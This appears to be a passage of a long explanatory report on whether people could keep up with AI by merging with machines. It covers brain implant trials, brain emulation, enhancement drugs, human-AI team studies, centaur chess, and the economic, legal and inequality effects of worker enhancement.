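| Feedback from AI research | More productive researchers, or emulated ones | No, if AI can do the research |
| Korinek and Suh, Restrepo | Emulations as machine workers | No, AI can do the same work |
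| Hanson's em economy | Emulations as the main workforce | Only if AI can't do the same work |

In the models that need a merger, machines cannot do some of the work. That could remain true for decades, particularly of physical work or work that the law reserves for people. But for a merger to determine how fast the economy grows, enhancement would have to arrive during that time and keep improving how well people do the specific tasks that limit growth. If machines learn those tasks first, a merger can no longer have that effect.

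People might still want to merge to keep up. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this would stay very different from building separate AI. They argue that the wealthiest enhanced people could move so far ahead that they would in effect be a separate species of artificially intelligent agents, and unenhanced people would face the same competition as before. A growth calculation supports their doubt. To keep pace with computing that grows by 25% a year, a person's ability would have to increase about 800-fold in thirty years. If the biological brain stayed as it is, the machine part would then do more than 99.8% of the work.

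## How far has the merging of brains and machines come?

As of late 2026, brain implants help people with severe paralysis speak, type and use a computer. No published trial has shown an implant making a healthy person better at a job. Whole brain emulation is much further off, since researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals, such as worms and flies.

### How an implant reads the brain

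An implanted brain-computer interface (BCI) has electrodes that pick up the brain's electrical activity, a decoder that estimates from this activity what the person is trying to do, and an output such as text or a moving cursor. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one in daily use. The participant is a man in his forties with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He can still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but only people who know his speech well can understand it.

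Surgeons placed 256 electrodes, each 1.5 mm long, in the brain of a man whose illness had impaired his speech. The electrodes sit in the area that controls the speech muscles, and wires through his skin connect them to computers on a cart. When he tries to speak, the electrodes record the firing of nearby neurons, and every 80 milliseconds a neural network estimates which of 39 English speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then selects the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on how he sounded before the illness can read them aloud. A second decoder uses the same electrodes to let him move a cursor by imagining hand movements.

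The decoder is trained on sentences whose wording is already known because the participant read them from a screen or confirmed them afterwards. It recognises attempts to move the mouth and doesn't need information about a sentence's meaning. Brain-computer interfaces have advanced furthest in speech and movement because the brain already produces orderly commands for them. Imagined speech is harder to decode, but Paradromics, a Texas company, has found distinct patterns of activity when its first participant only imagines speaking. According to Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, Elon Musk's company Neuralink has gone further and produced audible words from imagined speech, though it has yet to publish the data.

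Developers disagree about where to put the electrodes. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* explains that only electrodes inside the brain can detect the firing of individual neurons. Placing them requires opening the skull, with a small risk of infection and tissue damage. Synchron's Stentrode avoids opening the skull by sitting in a large vein next to the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The review *Brain-computer interface* describes it as 16 electrodes on an expanding stent, with a lead that runs out through the jugular vein to a receiver under the skin below the collarbone. The electrodes detect the brain's signals through the wall of the vein, so they pick up less detail.

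| Device | Where the electrodes sit | Electrodes | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroPort | In the brain | 96 | In research trials since 2004 |
| Neuralink N1 | In the brain | 1,024 | Cleared to start a pivotal trial |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the brain | 421 | Early trial, first implant in June 2026 |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a vein | 16 | Enrolment paused |
| NEO (China) | On the membrane around the brain | 8 | Approved for sale |

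### What people can do with one

The participant in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 words a minute. With his other options, a head-controlled mouse or specially practised interpreters, he communicated fewer than seven words a minute. He also kept his full-time job, which is the clearest economic benefit in the published trials.

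The study's two headline figures, 56 words a minute and 99% accuracy, come from different conditions. In tests with set sentences, the participant exceeded 99% accuracy at about 31 words a minute while voicing the words. When he mouthed them silently, which he found less tiring, he reached 50 words a minute at 96.5% accuracy. In ordinary conversation, he rated 53% of sentences as completely right from the start and corrected another 13%, while 26% were mostly right.

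Other speech implants have been faster but less accurate. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports a median of 78 words a minute for one participant, with a quarter of the words wrong. Newer systems turn brain signals into a voice without first producing text. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes one at the University of California, Davis, that let a trained singer with ALS sing a scale.

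In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had two participants type by attempting finger movements on an imagined keyboard. Each letter corresponded to moving a particular finger up, down or into a curl (Brown University, *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*, 2026). The faster participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The other reached 47 characters a minute (Nature Asia, 2026). The faster participant had started at 30 to 40 characters a minute, and *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* attributes the improvement to practice, since the decoder's design stayed the same.

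Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines the speed of each selection with the number of targets to choose from. Card and colleagues' participant achieved 2.9 bits per second on a grid of small squares, compared with 0.8 for an eye tracker. With larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 compared with 1.7, and it needs no surgery. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

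A healthy person would gain nothing from these speeds. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute and typing on a phone at 36, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. An implant that produces 56 words a minute is a great improvement for someone who had seven, but it would slow down someone who can talk. Trials enrol people with serious impairments because brain surgery on healthy volunteers would be hard to justify, so there is no direct evidence on whether implants can enhance healthy people.

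### How many people have one, and how safe is it?

There is no agreed worldwide count of people with implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that found 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another that found 214 patients using broader criteria. Neuralink has since given implants to more than 30 people. The total is at least about 100 and perhaps 250 or more, depending on what counts as a BCI.

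The best safety record comes from BrainGate, an academic trial that followed 14 people for an average of 872 days each. Xing and colleagues report 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. Each person therefore had about two events a year, and a serious one about every five and a half years. Half of the events were skin problems, mostly around the socket where the wires leave the head, which a fully implanted device wouldn't have. No infection inside the skull required hospital treatment. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept these risks, but it's much less clear why an office worker would.

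The lifespan of brain implants is uncertain. A woman in Utrecht used one on the surface of her brain for seven and a half years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Then her control became unreliable, although investigators found no technical fault. Electrodes that surgeons removed from three other people after roughly three to six years had damaged coatings and tips. In October 2026 Paradromics reported more than four years of stable recordings, though only in two sheep. On this evidence, a worker who relied on an implant throughout a forty-year career would need several operations.

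### Writing information in

Most of the benefits futurists expect from a merger would require information to flow into the brain as well. Speech implants don't do this. Other implants send small pulses of current through electrodes, which can produce a sense of touch in a paralysed hand or let a blind person see spots of light.

Xing and colleagues describe five people who received electrical pulses through brain implants over two to ten years. The pulses still caused touch sensations in one participant after ten years, but the current needed to feel them rose each year on average. Participants reported 53 sensations that continued after the pulses stopped. None was painful, and the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes. But the participants received only 623 hours of stimulation in 27 implant-years, or about 23 hours per person per year, so the study provides little evidence about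 the safety of an implant that stimulates the brain all day.

Adding knowledge to the brain would be much harder than adding a sensation of touch. The brain has a map of the body, so a surgeon can find the region for the index finger and stimulate it, but there is no comparable map for knowledge such as a rule of French grammar. A fact probably depends on the connections among many neurons, arranged differently in each person, and a single electrode excites many neurons around its tip at once. A decoder can also learn from its errors because the user knows what he meant to say, whereas nobody knows what pattern of activity would be correct for a new memory. Today an implant could deliver a fact only as a signal that the person perceives and then learns, as with reading.

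### The developers' results and plans

Neuralink announced in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, a pivotal trial, which a developer needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the approval covers the trial and not the implant. The company didn't say how many people would take part or when the trial would finish. Neuralink's ambitions go well beyond treating paralysis. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes a hope in Silicon Valley that human and artificial intelligence will "become one", and presents Arbaugh as an early example. Arbaugh's implant gave him control of a cursor. The AI in such a system interprets his intended movements but doesn't add to his reasoning, and he can consult a chatbot only as other people do.

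In June 2026, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that the brain-implant company Synchron was preparing a pivotal trial for that year. In November, Synchron stopped enrolling people in a trial of its second-generation device because of problems with the lead between the stent and the electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that Synchron has found no safety hazard and that the FDA did not order the pause. Ten people received the first-generation device, and one has had it for more than five years. Synchron has raised $345 million and works with Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI's models.

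Paradromics' first participant, a Michigan woman in her sixties, received her implant in June 2026 and by September was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone. The device is wireless and fully implanted, unlike the one Card and colleagues tested. The company gave no speed or overall error rate. In October the FDA let it recruit participants across the United States. The company also plans for users to query and control AI models more effectively, which its chief executive says they will be able to do "in the not-too-distant future".

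China was the first country to let a company sell an implanted BCI. In March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, which helps people with spinal injuries grasp objects using a powered glove (The Standard, *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device*). The device is less ambitious than Neuralink's. Surgeons place its eight sensors in a 90-minute procedure (The Next Web, 2026). The sensors rest on the dura, the membrane around the brain (Isaacs-Thomas, *ICYMI*, 2026). Eligible patients are aged 18 to 60 and have partial paralysis (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026). Neuracle, which developed NEO, told China Daily that it expected the first clinical use within the year (*Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod*, 2026). The Chinese government wants an internationally competitive BCI industry by 2030, and other Chinese groups are testing electrodes that go into the brain.

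Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, aims to merge brains and machines. It raised about $250 million in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It hopes to replace electrodes with engineered molecules that interact with neurons, and to send signals through tissue by ultrasound, so that a device could reach many more neurons without piercing the brain. The work is still at the research stage, but if it succeeded, it would remove the main reason healthy people have to refuse an implant.

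### Would a faster link make people think faster?

Musk has long argued that people will fall behind AI because they communicate with computers so slowly, by typing or speaking, and that an implant could speed this up. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology reject the premise in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, and argue that the muscles don't limit this rate.

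One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Pressing one of eight equally likely buttons conveys three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a predictable choice conveys less. English is very predictable. A reader who knows the beginning of a sentence can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters per second, and therefore about 10 bits per second. The same conversion, at five characters a word, gives rough figures for speech and for the implants above:

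| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Fastest speech implant, ignoring errors | 78 | 6.5 |
| Speech implant in daily use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |

Typing and talking both use muscles, so Zheng and Meister also examine mental feats. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A champion does this in about five and a half seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. Competitors who memorise strings of digits or shuffled packs of cards have broadly similar rates. The senses gather around a billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of this information before a person acts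 on it.

If Zheng and Meister are right, an implant could at best bring a paralysed person up to the speed of a healthy one, and most of the capacity of Vinge's proposed link of 100 bits per second would go unused. They remark that Musk could get the same benefit from a telephone, which engineers designed to match the rate of human speech.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate covers deliberate choices and leaves out most of what the brain does. A person running over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles in response to sight and touch. This is a good objection to using 10 bits as a measure of the whole brain, and it matters for implants that control a robotic arm or an exoskeleton. It supports the case for merger less, because a person keeping up with AI would need to understand and decide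 things faster, and Zheng and Meister measured those activities.

The text-based figures also leave out tone of voice, which carries meaning that a transcript lacks, and this is why the singer's scale matters. A few bits can also achieve a lot if the machine already has the context. For example, ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 plans that an AI has drawn up. But the person becomes more powerful here because the machine does more of the thinking, and this works equally well with a keyboard.

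Nobody has measured how much information an implant could extract from thoughts that never become actions, which is a more serious gap. Someone might form several half-finished ideas in the time it takes to express one. The memory contests suggest otherwise, but they test only what people can memorize exactly, a narrow kind of thinking. An implant that outperformed speech on an open-ended task would be strong evidence against the 10-bit limit, but existing implants are still too slow for this test.

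Even a perfect output channel would have a limited effect on work. If an office worker spends a fifth of the day typing and clicking, and an implant eliminates that time, the worker gets at most 25% more done. That would be a valuable one-time gain, equal to about ten years of productivity growth at 2.3% a year, but in the growth models human ability has to keep rising.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the 10-bit limit by running the entire mind faster. The first step is to produce a connectome, a map of every neuron and every connection between them. Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. AI software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

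| Nervous system | Neurons | What researchers had mapped by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | All of it, in 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,000 | The whole brain, in 2023 |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,000 | The whole brain, in 2024 |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain |

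A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. A wiring map is also not enough to emulate a brain, as forty years of work on the worm *C. elegans* have shown. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. Signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The best simulated worms can crawl towards food in a virtual environment, but their builders had to tune them to do so, and they don't reproduce all of a real worm's behaviour.

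Work on the fly has been more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a very crude simulation of nearly the whole fly brain. Every neuron followed the same simple rule, and the strength of each connection depended on the number of contacts on the map. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active. The model also identified circuits for grooming the antennae, and about nine in ten of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments. So wiring alone explains some reflexes surprisingly well. But the model doesn't learn, has no hormones and contains none of the memories of the fly it was based on. An em would need the skills its original had learned to do that person's job, and these may depend on details that electron microscopes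 don't show.

Maximilian Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a convincing mouse brain model might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s. He suggests that a human one might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s. Both estimates depend on success with much smaller brains first, and the human date is little more than an educated guess because nobody yet knows how much detail a model needs.

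AI has already sped up part of this work. Tracing a fly's neurons entirely by hand would have been impractical, and even with AI, correcting the adult fly map took about 33 person-years. In 2025 Google researchers described a system called PATHFINDER that made this proofreading up to 84 times as fast in mouse cortex. Proofreading accounts for most of the expected cost of a mouse map. The remaining tasks are physical, such as slicing, imaging and measuring how living neurons behave. AI can help less with these, so they could end up limiting progress.

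### Which is moving faster?

The number of electrodes in a human implant rose from 96 in 2004 to 1,024 in 2024, doubling about every six years. Complete connectomes, which map the connections between neurons, grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,000 in 2024, doubling about every four years. At that average pace, a complete connectome of the human brain would arrive around 2107, though the pace has been very uneven and was much faster at the end of the period. By comparison, the stock of AI chips doubles about every ten months.

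These are different quantities, and none measures usefulness directly. Better decoders have also improved implants faster than you would expect from the electrode counts. When Card and colleagues switched to a newer type of neural network, they cut the median wait for a finished sentence from 2.7 seconds to 1.8, using the same electrodes in the same person. BCIs can therefore benefit from AI progress without new surgery. But AI can't shorten a five-year test of an electrode's durability, and a volunteer's brain still needs time to heal.

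Kurzweil expected nanobots in the brain by about 2030. As of 2026, the only implanted brain-computer interface that a regulator has approved for sale does not enter the brain.

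## Could workers keep their place by enhancing themselves?

Transhumanists believe that people may and should use technology to exceed the biological limits of body and mind. Many see enhancement as an answer to automation. They argue that machines will outperform unenhanced people at more and more jobs but enhanced people can keep up, so workers should be able to enhance themselves.

Machines already outperform unaided people at many tasks, so the argument's first step is fairly safe. Its conclusion could also be right for reasons unrelated to work, since someone may simply want a better memory. But enhancement would protect jobs only if enhanced people could keep up with machines.

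### Who makes the argument

In *Human augmentation and the age of the transhuman*, Hughes (2018) expects automation to reduce the number of jobs while healthier old people stay in the workforce. Workers with the latest enhancements would then have a large advantage, as healthy and computer-literate workers do now. But the advantage is over other workers, so enhancement could determine who gets the remaining jobs without creating more. Hughes seems to accept this, because he also thinks highly automated economies will have to redistribute income and the remaining work.

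James Miller, an economist at Smith College, focuses more on growth. According to its publisher, BenBella Books, his book *Singularity Rising* considers drugs, originally meant for Alzheimer's patients and soldiers, that make all their users more intelligent and add percentage points to world growth. Singularity Weblog's *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* lists another of his scenarios, a human-machine merger that makes society fantastically wealthy. Hanson, in *Miller's Singularity Rising*, points out that Miller never says which path to superintelligence he thinks likely. Miller therefore gives reasons to want enhancement but doesn't predict that it will arrive in time to help workers.

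Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries more about control than about wages. He expects someone to build superintelligent AI eventually, and doubts that people using tools by hand could compete with it. Brain-computer interfaces could shorten each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and people might later upload their minds. According to CryptoSlate, he grants that this could give more power to already powerful people, so he wants open-source developers to lead the work. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, Trent McConaghy goes further and proposes speeding up the development of brain interfaces in response to superintelligence, which he thinks could be three to ten years away. That leaves very little time, since no published trial has yet shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at a job.

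Some futurists who take mass unemployment seriously don't rely on enhancing workers. In *Disbelieve?* (2024), an essay on his blog dw2, David Wood lists six responses to it: disbelieve, accept, resist, steer, simplify and enhance. He prefers the last, but by "enhance" he means reforming how the economy shares its output. He thinks most people will be unable to compete with machines however hard they try. Calum Chace, writing in Forbes (2025), argues that machines are improving faster than exponentially while human performance improves very slowly, if at all. A transhumanist could reply that enhancement is meant to speed up human improvement, but it would have to speed it up a great deal.

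### What a worker has to add

A firm deciding whether to employ an enhanced worker will compare what an AI system produces alone with what it produces when the worker is added. Suppose the system produces $200,000 worth of work a year alone and $230,000 with the worker. The worker adds $30,000, so the firm will pay no more than that, including its share of the cost of the implant. An implant that doubled what the worker could do without AI would not raise this limit unless it also increased what the worker adds to the AI system's output.

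Most research on people working with AI hasn't compared the combination with both people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that did. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

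One set of experiments in their sample shows how this can happen. Participants saw an AI's prediction before making their own choice, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both of these tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

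Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, enough for the average person with AI to outperform about 70% of people without it. But the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for this second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. They checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, so the data may contain errors. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, and the latest AI systems are probably harder for people to improve on than those in the sample.

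People often follow AI when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. In another study, recruiters given a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters given a deliberately flawed one. People also tend to discount AI advice when it is right.

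Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams do better when the person and the AI handle different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a clear success. A standard algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. This combination scored 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 that the algorithm achieved with either the person or the language model alone, whichever was better. If that gain translated directly into profit, the person would be worth up to $10,000 a year to a shop earning $100,000 and up to $1 million to a chain earning $10 million. People might therefore keep well-paid jobs overseeing large operations, but there are far fewer such jobs than workers.

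None of these experiments involved implants. An implant could deliver an AI's advice faster, but the combinations failed mainly because people didn't know when to accept it. A device might help if it improved their judgement or let the AI detect how sure they really were. Nobody has shown that either would make a combination better than AI alone.

### What happened to people in chess

Chess has the longest record of what happens to human partners after machines overtake people. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch 3½–2½, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. He then promoted "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. In these pairs, which became known as centaurs, the person judged strategy and picked promising lines of play, and the program calculated.

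For a while this worked very well. Shoresh reports in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) that centaurs beat both the best people and the best programs in tournaments between 2005 and 2008, so people were still useful partners eleven years after Deep Blue's victory. Kasparov observed that managing several programs skilfully could make up for weaker chess (*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, 2026).

In February 2010, however, Chow wrote in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that the amount a human contributes "keeps shrinking". One remaining job was to choose between programs when they disagreed, but according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now does that too. Correspondence players, who have days to think about each move and may use any program, now draw nearly all their top-level games. One contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World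 Correspondence Chess Champion* recalled a tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a veteran player calls his discipline "the canary in the coal mine".

The human contribution can turn negative as the program improves, even if the person's skill stays the same. Suppose a person corrects half of a program's bad moves but also replaces 2% of its good moves with bad ones. If 10% of the program's moves are bad, the person fixes 5% of all moves and spoils 1.8%, which is a clear gain. If only 1% are bad, the person fixes 0.5% and spoils almost 2%, so the program plays better alone.

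Workers will probably lose their role less completely than chess players did. The rules of chess never change, both players see the whole board, and draws become common when everyone plays nearly perfectly. A nurse or a sales manager often knows things that nobody has told the computer. Even in chess, Shoresh found in simulations that a human-machine team could in principle play much better than either member. But the team had to know which member to trust in a given position, and an expert could identify only a small part of these advantages. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that people's useful contribution may move elsewhere instead of disappearing. Workers would then have to keep finding new ways to help, and chess players found fewer of these over time.

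### Drugs and electrical stimulation

The enhancers already available to healthy people have small effects. Modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, keeps people awake and helps them concentrate on boring tasks. But a review cited in The New York Review of Books concluded that it hasn't been shown to improve general performance in students or in adults with fast-paced jobs. It seems to help people with weaker cognitive abilities most.

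In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of trials that gave healthy adults single doses of three drugs. Modafinil improved average performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, or about three points on an IQ scale, while dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. In the experiments above, access to AI improved performance by 0.53 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but workers who want to get more done would probably gain more from a chatbot than from one of these drugs.

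Drugs that make people try harder don't always improve their results either. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults a drug or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent more time and effort but found worse solutions. In a 2017 trial with 39 chess players, modafinil and methylphenidate made players think longer, so they lost more games on time. The drugs improved their results only when the researchers excluded those games.

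Electrical stimulation through the scalp has a weaker record. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions and found no reliable effect on healthy adults' thinking, though other researchers disputed how they had combined the data. These results show that it is hard to broadly improve a healthy brain, even when a treatment clearly affects wakefulness or effort. They don't show what a future implant could do, because it would work differently.

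### What enhancing a workforce would involve

Implants would also be expensive. If a device cost $60,000 including surgery and lasted six years, it would cost $10,000 a year, not counting time off work or the risk of complications. On the earlier estimate, an implant that eliminated all typing and clicking could raise an office worker's output by at most 25%, or $15,000 a year for someone who produces $60,000. It would barely be worth having, and dictation software could provide much of the same gain without surgery.

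The devices would also become obsolete. More than 350 blind people had received retinal implants from the American company Second Sight when it ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting them. Some were left with broken devices that nobody could repair. An office worker with an unsupported implant would also have to choose between keeping it and having another operation. Frequent upgrades would make this problem worse, and in the growth models, workers would need them because a single improvement soon loses its value.

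It isn't clear who should pay for enhancements. An employer that bought a worker's implant might want the worker to stay until it had recovered the cost, and the worker couldn't easily return the device on leaving. A worker who borrowed the money might lose the job to a machine before repaying the loan. Hughes expects people to demand public funding, because public health systems already pay for devices such as wheelchairs and cochlear implants. He thinks countries that refuse will fall behind economically. That risk is a good reason to fund enhancements that make workers more productive, but not those that only help one applicant beat another.

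If ten equally able people apply for one job and only one buys an implant for $10,000 a year, that person gets the job. If all ten buy one, each has the same chance as before, and together they spend $100,000 a year. The employer may gain a better worker, but nine of the applicants have paid for an implant and still don't get the job. Sports federations ban many drugs partly to prevent this kind of race, and Korinek and Stiglitz point out that most other fields have no such rules.

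Workers can feel pressure to enhance themselves without being ordered to. Hughes compares this pressure to the expectation that employees answer messages at all hours. In *The Runaway Train of Cognitive Enhancement*, Al-Rodhan (2019) expects wealthy people to get enhancers first and employers to push overworked people even harder. If everyone could concentrate for twelve hours, a twelve-hour day might become normal, and workers would lose their free time without gaining a lasting advantage.

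An implant would also produce data about the worker's brain. Some mining and trucking companies already give drivers headbands that estimate tiredness from brain waves, which can prevent accidents. A manager could use the same kind of signal to track how often an office worker's attention wandered. Unlike a headband, an implant would stay in after the shift ended, so it could keep collecting data at home.

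### Willingness and the law

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about brain implants that would help people process information faster and more accurately. 78% said they wouldn't want one and 20% said they would. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad. In a similar Pew survey in 2016, 32% said they wanted one. The questions differed, so interest may not have fallen, but there is no sign of growing demand. Answers to a hypothetical question are a weak guide to what people would do if their colleagues had implants and were getting promoted.

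In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. It also advises against non-medical use by children and young people. But governments don't have to follow it, and consent means less when workers could lose their jobs for refusing.

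Binding laws cover only parts of the problem. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information extracted from it. Colorado and California both added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but only California's law covers data about people acting as employees. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably covers headsets that detect boredom but not those that detect tiredness in drivers.

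Several US states, including Wisconsin since 2006, forbid employers from requiring implanted microchips. Legislators had identification tags in mind, but similar laws could protect people who refuse a brain implant. These laws wouldn't stop employers from hiring whoever performed best, so they would do little to keep workers from competing through enhancement.

### When only the rich can keep up

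Enhancement could also widen the gap between rich and poor. Korinek and Stiglitz note that human intelligence varies little compared with the distance between people and the next most intelligent species. If people could buy intelligence, the wealthiest could become far more productive than everyone else. They would have a strong reason to keep buying, because other wealthy people could otherwise overtake them. Everyone else would have to rely on technology in the public domain.

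Faster progress would widen the gap between the two groups. Suppose patents keep each new design exclusive for 20 years. If designs improve by 2% a year, the newest is about 1.5 times as good as the best free one. At 10% a year it is nearly seven times as good, and at 30% it is 190 times as good. Explosive progress could therefore leave most people much further behind even if every design eventually became free.

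Real incomes could then fall for everyone else. Korinek and Stiglitz describe this happening mainly to people who compete with separate AI systems for land and energy, but enhanced people who got far enough ahead would have the same effect. In that case, enhancement would protect the people who could afford it and make everyone else worse off.

This outcome isn't inevitable. Korinek and Stiglitz compare enhancement to healthcare, which some countries treat as a right and others distribute largely by ability to pay. Current drugs seem to help people with weaker abilities most. According to BenBella Books, in one of Miller's scenarios technology reduces inequality by offsetting the mental toll of growing up in poor surroundings. If enhancement only brings people closer to the best a human brain can do, those who start later can catch up, but if it connects them to AI that keeps improving, the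 people with the newest connection can stay ahead indefinitely.

### An "occupational singularity"

*The occupational singularity*, an unfinished draft by Albuquerque, Araujo and Albuquerque, models how machines change what people do with their time. It defines an occupational singularity as the point when machines' mental abilities begin to destroy, disrupt and create occupations at an unprecedented and accelerating pace. Occupations here include unpaid ones, such as leisure and caring for a family, as well as jobs.

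Their economy has two sectors. The "legacy" sector depends on skills that machines can't take over, such as raising children. The "cybernetics" sector depends on skills they can, such as calculating. Output per worker in the second sector is

y = k^β · (M·r + H)^(1−β)

where k is equipment that helps workers, r is machines that replace them, M is the productivity of those machines and H is the productivity of the workers. (The letters here are simpler than those in the draft.) The exponent β measures the importance of equipment. Firms buy no replacement machines until M exceeds

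[β/(1−β)] · H/k

At that point, a dollar spent replacing workers earns as much as a dollar spent equipping them. The growth rate of wages in this sector then equals the growth rate of H minus β times the growth rate of M.

Albuquerque and colleagues don't discuss implants, but an implant would raise H. Doubling H would double the threshold for automation, but only until firms had bought correspondingly more equipment for the enhanced workers. After automation begins, workers have to keep improving just to keep their wages steady. If β is 0.5 and replacement machines improve by 30% a year, workers must improve by 15% a year, which would make them about 66 times as productive after thirty years. Albuquerque and colleagues assume that the machines' improvement eventually slows, so wages needn't fall forever. Labour's share of income still falls to zero, because technology owners' income grows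 without limit relative to everyone else's.

People who lose their jobs in the model either move to the legacy sector or stop working for pay. Albuquerque and colleagues see signs of this in the United States, where labour's share of income has fallen and men aged 25 to 54 work fewer hours on average. These trends fit their theory, but trade, market concentration and other changes could also explain them. The draft compares the model's general predictions with the data but does not test the model against these other explanations.

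### Other ways to protect workers

The alternatives to enhancement differ most in what happens if machines eventually learn every job.

| Response | If some tasks still need people | If machines can do everything |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Raises pay if it improves those tasks | Fails unless enhanced people cost less than machines |
| Retraining | Helps people move to those tasks | Leaves nothing to retrain for |
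| Wider ownership of capital | Adds to wages | Can replace wages |
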